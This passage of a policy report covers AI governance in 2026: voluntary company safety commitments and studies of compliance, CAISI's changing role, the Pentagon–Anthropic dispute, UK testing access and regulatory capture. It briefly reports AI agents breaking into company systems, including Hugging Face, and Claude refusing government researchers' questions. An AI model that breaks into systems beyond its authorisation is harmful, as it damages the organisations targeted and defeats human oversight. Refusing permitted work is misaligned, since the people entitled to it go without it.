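Critics objected to the same flexibility. Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reports that the law professor Kimberlee Weatherall called the accord "deeply unimpressive" because companies could define safety for themselves, and that the AI governance specialist Luiza Jarovsky noted that it did not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls". "Alignment" usually means that a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster"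 in Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026).

The critics' best evidence was the summer's break-ins by AI agents, which happened at companies that already had internal controls. The break-ins show that the first two layers are not enough by themselves. Outside audits, the third layer, might still have worked, since the accord adds them partly to find weaknesses that the company has missed. Their value depends heavily, though, on details the companies have yet to decide.

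The Cato Institute also criticized a gap on the government's side that critics of self-regulation mostly overlooked. The accord does not settle when officials may intervene, on what grounds or with what tools. A company could comply with all four layers and still face something like the export controls that the government placed on Anthropic's models in June. Under the accord, the companies still control the safety work and the government still controls its own interventions.

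### How companies treated their 2023 promises

Five of the accord's six signatories, all except xAI, had already made similar promises to the Biden White House. In 2023 it obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, including Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI, and Apple joined in July 2024.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assessed whether the 16 companies had kept these promises. The team divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses, and searched the companies' own publications up to 31 December 2024 for evidence. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-question pairs, and the whole team discussed disagreements.

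On average, the companies had public evidence for 53% of the items. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77%, Microsoft at 73%, Meta at 67% and Nvidia at 50%. Apple scored lowest at 13%, but it had signed less than six months before the cut-off date, while the others had signed more than 15 months before it.

Protecting **model weights** had the lowest average score of any commitment, at 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief would need them to copy the model. (The paper also gives the average as 22.9%, but the individual scores it reports fit 17%.) The next weakest area that Wang and colleagues discuss is outside reporting of flaws, at 34%, with eight companies scoring zero.

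The separate items varied even more.

| Item | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Reporting what the model can do | 16 |
| Joining a body for sharing information | 16 |
| Sharing non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Attacking models to test for all the risks named in the commitments | 2 |
| Giving trust and safety teams real authority or resources | 2 |
| Having a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
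| Helping citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Every company got credit for joining an information-sharing body because all of them belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, through their testing agreements with the institute. Joining a consortium takes little effort and looks good, whereas letting officials examine an unreleased model takes time and means giving up some secrecy. We would expect this pattern if companies interpret whatever a promise leaves open in the way that demands the least of them.

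Secrecy could also explain much of the shortfall. Wang and colleagues scored public evidence, and a company that protects its model weights well has good reason not to describe how. They acknowledge this, and that only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A score of 53% therefore does not mean that companies broke 47% of their promises.

High scores can also mislead. The commitment on marking AI-generated sound and images had the highest average, 92%, partly because companies that made no such models automatically passed. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. The study also can't show which of the measures companies would have taken without the commitments.

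The researchers' disagreements over whether companies had kept their commitments are some of the best evidence that the commitments were vague. The two scorers initially gave the same answer in 76% of cases, while random guessing would have produced agreement about half the time. Wang and colleagues name ambiguous wording as a main source of disagreement. If two careful readers with written criteria cannot agree on whether a company kept a promise, a regulator would struggle to prove that the company broke it.

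Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be more precise, suit each company's role in the industry, and let the public check the results. For example, companies could publish a report six months after signing on what they had done to keep each promise. On that schedule, the signatories of the White House Accord would report by the end of March 2027, but they have not promised to.

### The Seoul commitments

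Much less is known about the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies agreed to publish safety frameworks explaining what level of risk from their models would be intolerable and how they would stay below it. They also agreed not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

Several signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have published frameworks. Publication is easy to check and is the easiest part of the promise to keep. No study seems to have examined the companies' conduct since then item by item, as Wang and colleagues did for the 2023 commitments.

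In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) rated six ways of governing AI, from American courts' use of sentencing software to leading developers' voluntary commitments, on qualities such as accountability and resilience. Rost judged that the voluntary commitments had the weakest institutional design of the six, though in practice they governed the most capable AI systems. The ratings are one person's judgements of how the arrangements work and do not measure how many promises the companies kept.

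Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fit the Seoul promise not to release a model with unacceptable risks. But both companies had other reasons, and neither case shows that the promise caused the decision. A better test would be a profitable model that a company withheld only because the model had crossed a limit in the company's own framework. Even then, the company would have set that limit itself and could have changed it.

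### The case for vague terms

A major advantage of vague agreements is that people can sign them quickly. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and by the end of September six rival companies had signed a document that specifically mentions models hacking into systems. Negotiating a common test for such behaviour would almost certainly have taken longer. Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen make the same case for non-binding international rules in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*. Such rules can have some influence while governments are too slow to agree on binding ones.

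Vague wording also lets people who disagree about what should happen next sign the same agreement. Trump has resisted calls for new AI safety rules, while Amodei wants the federal government to regulate the industry. Both could accept a sentence in the accord saying that it might make sense, over time, to turn its steps into law.

Detailed terms can become outdated, a risk The National Law Review warns of in rules that prescribe every technical safeguard. They can also leave gaps. The July 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and named GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the models a new one had to surpass. A company well behind the leaders could have signed them without promising anything about its next product. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than each company's own best model.

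Precise targets can make safety worse. Hart and colleagues cite work by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed that strong rewards for one goal can lead people to neglect others. If an agreement requires 500 tests, for instance, a developer might run 500 easy ones. Wang and colleagues likewise see an advantage in voluntary measures, because companies can try different methods and focus on something other than reducing their legal risk.

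These are good reasons to leave the choice of tests open. They are much weaker reasons for leaving out rules on publication and on who may delay a release, because those rules need not change with every new model. The accord could have required, in one sentence, that each company publish its auditor's main findings, and that requirement would make as much sense in 2030 as in 2026. The signatories probably left it out because they did not want to publish the findings or could not agree to, rather than because it was difficult to write.

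## When parts of government want different things

A company that makes an agreement with the government may find that different parts of the government want different things. In March 2026 the US Department of Defense punished Anthropic for limiting the military use of its AI. In June the Commerce Department stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models. In September a White House office asked American developers to withhold new models from British testers until US agencies had examined them. The administration reportedly reversed that request within weeks.

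### One agent, several principals

Economists call an agent that several principals try to influence a **common agent**. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) distinguishes two ways this happens. Several principals may hand a decision to the same agent, as when a few manufacturers use one sales company, or they may try to sway an agent who already controls the decision. AI developers are mostly in the second position, since they decide what to build and release while ministries, security agencies and foreign governments compete to influence them.

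When multiple principals each set their own rewards for an agent whose effort they cannot observe, the agent usually does something different from what they would have arranged together. Dixit (2002) used this idea in *Incentives and Organizations in the Public Sector* to explain why incentives in government are often weak.

Suppose department A wants thorough safety tests and department B wants public services to adopt AI quickly. Each can pay a developer for measured results, and a unit of result is worth 1 to the department that wants it. The measurements are unreliable, so this pay depends partly on luck, and a developer that dislikes risk wants compensation for that. If the departments act together, the best reward per unit is

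1/(1 + *λ*)

where *λ* (lambda) is larger when effort is more costly, measurement is poorer or the developer dislikes risk more. If *n* departments act separately, the developer's net reward is only

1/(1 + *nλ*)

With two departments and *λ* = 1, the rewards are:

| Reward per unit of result | Safety tests | Faster adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Both departments acting together | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| From department A, acting separately | 2/3 | −1/3 |
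| From department B, acting separately | −1/3 | 2/3 |
| Net reward when they act separately | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The minus signs mean that each department charges the developer for succeeding at the other's task. Department A's charge is high when B's payment is high, which makes the developer's income steadier. Department A gains because the developer then accepts a lower fixed fee from it. The charge also discourages work on adoption, but B bears that loss.

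The developer works a third less on both tasks. With four departments and four tasks, the net reward would fall to 1/5. If the tasks compete for the same engineers, the charges grow, because each department also wants the engineers to work on its own task.

One department can refuse contracts to a company because of a safeguard that another department values. This has a similar effect to billing the company for passing the other department's tests, which real departments don't do. In the example, both departments also have the same means of influence. If one can harm the developer far more than the other, the developer will probably do what that department wants.

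### CAISI's changing instructions

CAISI is an agent with several principals. It is part of the Commerce Department, Congress approves its budget, the White House can override the department, and developers decide whether to let it test their models.

When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the office in June 2025, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security." He promised that it would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reported that the office would also look for hidden weaknesses in foreign models. There is a reasonable case for an office with so little money to concentrate on severe dangers that its staff know how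 to test for.

Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, objected that the office was now meant to be industry's main point of contact, whereas the old institute was supposed to work with universities and civil society too. She also described the same tension under President Biden, when officials at a November 2023 workshop proposed a working group on society and technology that later became a group on safety and security. The Trump administration therefore pushed further in a direction the institute had already begun to take.

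#### A director for four days

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job, according to Transformer. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI. The Hindustan Times reported that some officials felt the decision stemmed from the administration's feud with Anthropic.

*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) includes a milder account from the Commerce Department. The department said it chose a different director, Chris Fall, while Burns was still going through the hiring formalities. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve.

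This account does not explain why the department changed its mind. The feud is a plausible reason, but the evidence for it comes from unnamed officials. Officials could also fairly have questioned whether Burns should judge his former employer's models, although none is known to have given that as the reason.

Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, resigned after three months. The administration did not say why, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. That month the White House had also started Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software flaws, and left CAISI off the list of participants.

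#### The halt to publication

In May the White House told CAISI to take down its announcement of the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In June, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out Trump's new executive order, according to people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal (the Hindustan Times carried the story).

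A short pause made sense because officials needed to decide which results were safe to release once the order's classified tests began. But the pause continued after the White House finished its testing framework in August, and the administration does not seem to have publicly explained the extra months.

The silence also works against the administration's own goals. CAISI had published assessments of Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, and these could help American companies decide whether to trust the models.

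#### Closer to the White House

In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the office to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official blamed problems coordinating with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Lutnick had reportedly invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the office about six months earlier, so the White House was not simply taking staff from his department.

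The Associated Press reported in November that the White House had asked officials at the office to report to it informally. The story, which La Nación ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, relied on two former government officials. Critics feared that political appointees might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, said the administration was treating model safety as a matter for secret executive decisions, at the expense of privacy, civil rights and consumer protection. Others thought that being closer to Trump could bring the office more prominence and money.

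Experts who work close to the president may have more influence than CAISI had on the export controls, but they are also closer to officials who want a particular answer. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a test result, but outsiders would struggle to find out if someone did, because the office publishes nothing. An informal reporting line makes tampering even harder to detect, because it is unclear whose instructions the staff followed.

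Some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to another department because Commerce's main mission is economic growth. The departments of Energy, State and War have been suggested, according to Transformer. Each has useful expertise, but also goals of its own. An office inside the Department of War, for example, would have to judge models that the department wanted to use as weapons or for planning attacks.

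### Officials who disagreed, and companies that chose between them

Officials in the Trump administration competed to shape its AI policy in 2026. Their positions are known mostly from anonymous sources in the Hindustan Times, Transformer and Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

| Official | Post | Reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Sean Cairncross | National cyber director | More weight for security in evaluating models, and more say over the process |
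| Scott Bessent | Treasury secretary | More weight for security, and renewed contact with Anthropic because Mythos could endanger the financial system |
| David Sacks | Former AI czar, later an outside adviser | Testing should not slow the release of models |
| Ryan Baasch | Deputy director of the National Economic Council | Terms that suit the industry, and federal law that overrides state AI laws |

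Shared goals did not guarantee agreement. Cairncross and Bessent both wanted more attention to security, yet Axios reported a clash between them.

The contest affected the export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. CAISI seems to have tested the restricted model days before it went offline, and someone briefed Fall on its abilities, but Transformer concluded that the evaluations had little effect on the outcome. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. When Lutnick ended the controls, he said the company had dealt with the government's safety concerns. Restoring access may have required both technical fixes and pressure from senior officials.

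Anthropic already had a channel to Wiles. While the company was suing the Department of War, she had arranged to meet Amodei in April about Mythos (Boak and O'Brien, 2026, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*). A company that answers to several parts of government can look for the one that most wants what it offers.

OpenAI lobbied officials to preserve CAISI's power when security officials were gaining influence. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, praised the office's sophisticated tests and its relationships with developers. The company may have wanted expert testers, or testers less likely than an intelligence agency to delay its models. Either motive would have led it to lobby for CAISI.

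### Which government tests first

Governments can also disagree with each other. In September 2026, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, a senior American official said the White House wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models. The official also noted that the companies were American and said the request was existing policy for every new frontier model.

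The security argument has some force. If a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, each additional organisation that holds it is another place from which thieves could take it. Repairing important systems first reduces the damage thieves could do. But UK AISI is good at finding faults in the models themselves. Transformer reported that OpenAI's published safety information on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. If British testers are kept out, a model could reach customers with such faults still in it.

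Testing in sequence also takes longer. Suppose a developer will wait 10 days, and the American and British testers each need 7. Both can finish if they work at the same time, but if the British must wait for the Americans, the tests take 14 days and the second can't finish within the developer's limit. Testing in sequence can thus make the partners' goals incompatible even when all three want both tests to happen.

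enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of the Politico story, noted that the request left the companies to choose between disappointing UK AISI and displeasing the White House. Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model. It said the model was available only to a set of American organisations, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to foreign partners as soon as possible. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but wrote that his institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

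This doesn't show that OpenAI defied the request, since it may have shared GPT-6 Astra before the request arrived or after the Americans had finished. Anthropic's choice is easier to understand. Three months earlier, the US government had shut down Anthropic's best models for more than two weeks, while UK AISI could at worst complain.

British officials played down the problem. The government said it was still working closely with Washington and both companies, and that no country could tackle the risks alone, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The news was awkward for Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who was at the United Nations that week proposing that the institute take a leading role in AI safety. He wanted a single set of global principles, which Trump dismissed as a "globalist scheme".

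On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position, so developers could again share models with UK AISI before release. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributed the change to lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported that neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies immediately commented.

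The reversal removed an American objection but gave Britain no right to any model. UK AISI now depends on the goodwill of both the developer and the developer's home government. In a speech the next day, Narayan was due to argue that Britain needed to develop more of the technology itself to have a greater say in how countries use it.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Department of War was Anthropic's customer, so unlike a testing institute, it could withhold payment. It used this power to press for fewer restrictions.

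Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks, and the armed forces used Claude for work such as intelligence analysis and planning operations. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) set out two uses that Anthropic would not accept.

- **Mass domestic surveillance.** Amodei argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.
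- **Fully autonomous weapons**, which select and attack targets with no human involved. Amodei did not reject them for ever. He wrote that present models were too unreliable, and that the department had turned down an offer of joint research to improve them.

The department wanted the right to "any lawful use" of Claude. It threatened to drop Claude, to name Anthropic a supply chain risk, or to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to make Anthropic remove the safeguards. Amodei called the last two threats contradictory, because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. The department could have replied that relying on a product someone else can restrict is most dangerous when the product is essential.

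#### A dispute about who decides

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, DW reported. Taken at face value, these aims were compatible with both of Anthropic's limits.

The parties still could not agree on a contract. Anthropic said the department's last proposal included legal language that would let the department disregard the safeguards at will, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). Fortune suggested that the two sides might define "autonomous" and "surveillance" differently. For instance, buying location data in bulk is legal, so a contract for any lawful use would allow Claude to analyse the data, but Anthropic might call that mass surveillance.

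The dispute was therefore largely about who would decide doubtful cases. "Any lawful use" would leave them to the department, while Anthropic's terms would also give the company a say, which it might use to object during a war.

The best argument for the Pentagon is that voters can remove a president but have no say in who runs Anthropic. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argued that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. A supplier that can withhold or alter an important technology creates a risk even if it means no harm.

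The best argument for Anthropic is that a supplier may decline to sell a product for a job it cannot do safely. Amodei accepted that the department could choose another contractor and offered to help with the switch. The government could have respected both sides' freedom by refusing to buy Claude, but it went much further.

#### Two laws and two rulings

In late February and early March, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth named Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) called the official record justifying these actions "slim".

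Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic challenged him in two courts. Two law firm analyses, Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), explain why the results differed.

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A section of the code governing the armed forces | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
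| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 2026 | For the government, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes, and Anthropic had none | No |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No, it acted because contract talks failed |

The appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable. According to Steptoe, it relied on two incidents: Claude had declined to answer questions from some government researchers, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The second incident is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement in February that the company had never objected to particular military operations. Anthropic had since fixed the refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, and the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. The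 dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required malice.

The rulings by the appeals court and the San Francisco court concern how far a government may go against a supplier that insists on limits like Anthropic's. Neither court decided whether those limits were wise.

#### Where the dispute stands

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The administration urged the judges on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

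Two days later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, repeated on television that Anthropic was a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported him as saying that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which make up much of the work of the department's suppliers. These limits sound much broader than Amodei's two exceptions. Michael may have had other parts of the terms in mind, or he may have read the exceptions more broadly than Anthropic does.

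Michael also said that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for war activities. But after the talks collapsed, the Pentagon had used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran. That weakens the claim that Claude was too unreliable for use in war, although an army at war cannot replace its software immediately.

Seventeen former national security officials, who served under presidents of both parties, asked the appeals court to reconsider. They argued that no company could keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). "No company" is too strong, because Anthropic kept its limits and still sold shares in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. But Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business (Defense News,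 *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). A smaller developer might not survive such a loss, and would have good reason to give way.

This is close to Dixit's model. One part of the government asks developers to build safeguards, and another penalizes a developer for having them. The safeguards differ, though, because CAISI tests for dangers like help with biological weapons, while the Pentagon objected to limits on its own conduct. A developer could satisfy both by restricting public use and leaving military use unrestricted, but only if it agreed that military use should be unrestricted.

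### Safety and investment in the same British agreement

British ministers have often put safety and growth in the same document. In February 2025, on the day they renamed the AI Safety Institute, they announced a memorandum with Anthropic that covered both the use of Claude in public services and cooperation with the institute on security research.

The July 2025 memorandum with OpenAI had the same structure. Under it, UK AISI would receive more technical information, and OpenAI would explore investment in British data centres and help the government find uses for AI in areas such as education and justice. In December 2025 the government agreed a partnership with Google DeepMind that included an automated laboratory for materials science, tools for British scientists and joint safety research with the institute.

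Such packages make sense because UK AISI cannot demand access to a model. Britain therefore needs to offer developers something, and a large public-sector customer is more attractive to them than a request for free access. Developers also deal with one government that has already weighed its goals, so they avoid some of the contradictory demands they met in Washington. Burnham said in September 2026 that he was looking for the "sweet spot" between encouraging AI and ensuring its safety.

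The drawback is that more is now at stake in a dispute about safety. The minister responsible for UK AISI might be hoping for an OpenAI data centre when the institute publishes a damaging report on OpenAI's newest model. If separate departments were responsible for safety and investment, they would have to argue, and somebody might leak the argument, but a minister responsible for both can settle the matter privately.

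No published evidence suggests that Britain has softened a finding to protect an investment. UK AISI found vulnerabilities in leading models after these agreements, which is some evidence that Britain has not done so, though developers chose which vulnerabilities to mention. A case in which the institute wanted to publish something that endangered a large investment would be a better test.

The packages also gave ministers less influence than they might have hoped. Anthropic had a memorandum with Britain when it withheld Mythos 5.1. Business from British public services is worth something to the company, but the US government could stop it from selling its best models to anyone abroad.

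### Cautious about what?

The main disputes of 2026 poorly fit the common picture of AI safety policy as a cautious state restraining a hurried company. That picture describes disputes over testing time fairly well, and it fits the EU's AI Office better than any American body.

| Dispute | Wanted more restriction | Wanted less |
|---|---|---|
| Should the law require tests before release? | OpenAI | Trump administration |
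| May foreigners use Mythos 5 and Fable 5? | Commerce Department | Anthropic |
| May the military use Claude for any lawful purpose? | Anthropic | Department of War |
| May British testers see a model before American ones have finished? | Office of the National Cyber Director | British government |

Anthropic and the US government each wanted looser limits on AI in one case and tighter limits in another, but neither was inconsistent. Anthropic thought Fable 5 was safe enough for foreign customers but Claude was too unreliable to choose targets on its own. The administration wanted fewer limits on how its own forces could use AI and more limits on how foreigners could use it.

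In the last three disputes, the Trump administration tried to keep the decision for itself, whether that meant more restriction or less. A desire for control explains its conduct better than caution or haste does. The first dispute fits this less well, because the administration turned down compulsory testing, which would have given the government more control. Officials such as Sacks, who feared that tests would slow the industry, may have had more influence on that question than Cairncross did.

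These disputes are not a representative sample. They became news partly because the roles were surprising, while a developer that quietly cuts a test from ten days to five gets no press coverage. Companies may well be in a hurry most of the time. A developer's refusal to sell for one purpose is little evidence of how long it will wait before a launch, and a ministry that fears foreign hackers may not care whether the same model is safe for its own army.

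## How close cooperation can change the regulator's own goals

Partners can also stop disagreeing because one has changed its mind for bad reasons. An official who works with a developer for years may start to see an on-time launch as her own success, and a colleague who wants another month of tests as a nuisance. To outsiders, this looks much like a partnership that works well.

**Regulatory capture** happens when a regulator comes to serve the interests of the firms it oversees. Something similar can happen to a testing institute without legal powers, because its staff still decide how thoroughly to test and what to report.

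A regulator that agrees with a company has not necessarily been captured. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and that industry influence brought about through a particular mechanism. This excludes bad rules that officials devised themselves and good rules that a company argued for. Under this definition, capture can also occur while the regulator's goals stay the same, for example if a company misleads it.

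### Five routes and their innocent explanations

| Route | What would count as evidence | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on a firm's expertise | Officials accept the firm's technical claims and ignore equally good evidence from outsiders | The firm knows most about its own product |
| Movement of staff | Officials treat a likely future employer more gently than they treat other firms | Few people have the skills, so the same people work on both sides |
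| Funding | Decisions become more lenient as the firms' share of the budget grows, although the products are no safer | Fees pay for more and better staff |
| Shared deadlines | Decisions bunch just before the deadline and turn out worse than others | Difficult cases use up all the time available |
| Lobbying over the agenda | Officials drop a problem after companies object, with no new evidence or legal reason | The companies pointed out a real mistake |

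*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to regulatory capture because it changes fast, companies know more about it than officials do, and a few firms control most of the resources. Policymakers who recognise how little they know turn for help to those firms, which have a stake in the answer. Asking developers how their models work is part of an official's job, so it is more revealing whether she also asks others and what she does when they disagree. UK AISI's staff can check a developer's claims with their own tests.

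Officials' moves from regulators to companies are hard to interpret, even though they are easy to find. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, examined the case of a Commission manager who left in July 2024 after more than 25 years, most of them in the competition department. He became a senior manager for competition and regulatory matters at a multinational company. The Ombudsman found no maladministration in how the Commission had handled the risk of a conflict of interest, but this finding is little evidence of how the prospect of such a job affects an official's earlier decisions.

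Taxpayers fund UK AISI and CAISI, so dependence on industry money is a smaller worry for them than for many regulators, but their dependence on developers for access to models could have a similar effect.

Groups other than AI developers might also capture an AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the income of many established groups, including lawyers, media companies and people in education and health care. A regulator that banned a safe AI tutor to protect teachers' jobs would also be serving a special interest. The paper argues that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules that keep out competitors, and that capture need not involve corruption.

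### Seventeen interviews in early 2024

Wei and colleagues studied how companies were influencing American policy on general-purpose AI. Much of this influence happens in private, so they held 17 interviews with experts in January and February 2024, one of them with a group. Two interviews were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five were with academics and other researchers, six were with people from American civil society, and four were with people from European and British organisations. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

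The interviewer showed the experts a list of ways in which companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

| Way of influencing policy | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influencing academic research | 10 |
| Managing information, usually by withholding it | 9 |
| Using technical or social status | 7 |
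| Influencing the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |
| Obstructing procedures | 1 |
| Overloading officials with information | 1 |

Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They worried mainly that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using rules to affect competition, which critics often accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of wanting to do.

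The counts show what a small group of experts considered important, and the list may have prompted some of their answers. The counts do not measure how often companies used each method or whether it worked. It would also be hard to agree on which outcomes qualify as capture, since the interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation.

Some examples show how hard it is to separate help from influence. A former congressional staffer said that technically trained staff, whose posts companies sometimes fund, make the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. That could mean industry money weakens good laws, or that people who understand the technology prevent bad ones. The same staffer said companies like to argue about technical details because they have far more data than anyone else.

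The interviews are early evidence about lobbying. They took place before any developer had signed a testing agreement with the US government, so they cannot show whether joint testing changes the testers' goals.

### Who could talk to the drafters of the EU Code

Later evidence comes from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Lawmakers had added general-purpose AI to the AI Act late in the legislative process and left the related duties rather vague, so the code's drafters had a lot to decide. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, which began in September 2024, and about 1,000 stakeholders expressed interest in taking part. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) concludes that industry participation significantly shaped the code.

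The most detailed account of the process is Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), an investigation by two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying. They interviewed insiders and obtained confidential lobbying papers. They report that developers had special workshops with the experts who chaired the working groups, and that about 350 other organisations could not attend. Sources said that the AI Office never sent out the promised minutes.

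These organisations took part in large online meetings, where they had to submit questions beforehand and could not unmute themselves. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were still possible. Google, however, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered developers.

A reasonable explanation for the unequal access is that developers knew what was technically feasible and would have to carry out the measures. This explains the workshops better than the missing minutes. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) also objected that only leading American companies saw a late version of the text. Nemitz had recently retired from a senior post at the Commission.

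The clearest sign of influence concerns discrimination. The second draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that developers had to assess. Google and Microsoft asked the drafters, in identical words, to make this assessment optional, and the third draft did so. Similarly, the copyright chapter's duty to carry out "copyright due diligence" on other people's datasets became a duty to make reasonable efforts to get adequate information.

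The identical wording suggests that the companies coordinated, and the timing fits the claim that they succeeded. But the companies had also argued that the Code went further than the AI Act allowed, and this argument may have convinced the chairs. A written explanation for each major change would have made it easier to tell whether the chairs were persuaded or pressured.

The investigation ended before the Commission published the final Code in July 2025. Every signatory to the Code's safety chapter must assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Discrimination did not return to this list, although signatories must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Meta refused to sign even this version, so the industry did not get everything it wanted.

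The Commission may have made concessions without coming to share the companies' goals. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that some in the EU judged the Code's success by whether large companies signed it, so a company could get concessions by threatening not to sign. If so, the Commission put one of its own goals, political credit, ahead of another, public safety. The public would still end up with the same text as if the Commission had adopted the companies' goals.

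#### The consultants

The three organisations that the Commission hired to help run the drafting all had ties to developers. The consultancy Wavestone won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024, while it was supporting the AI Office. Intellera had been bought by Accenture, which calls itself a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The think tank CEPS had Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members.

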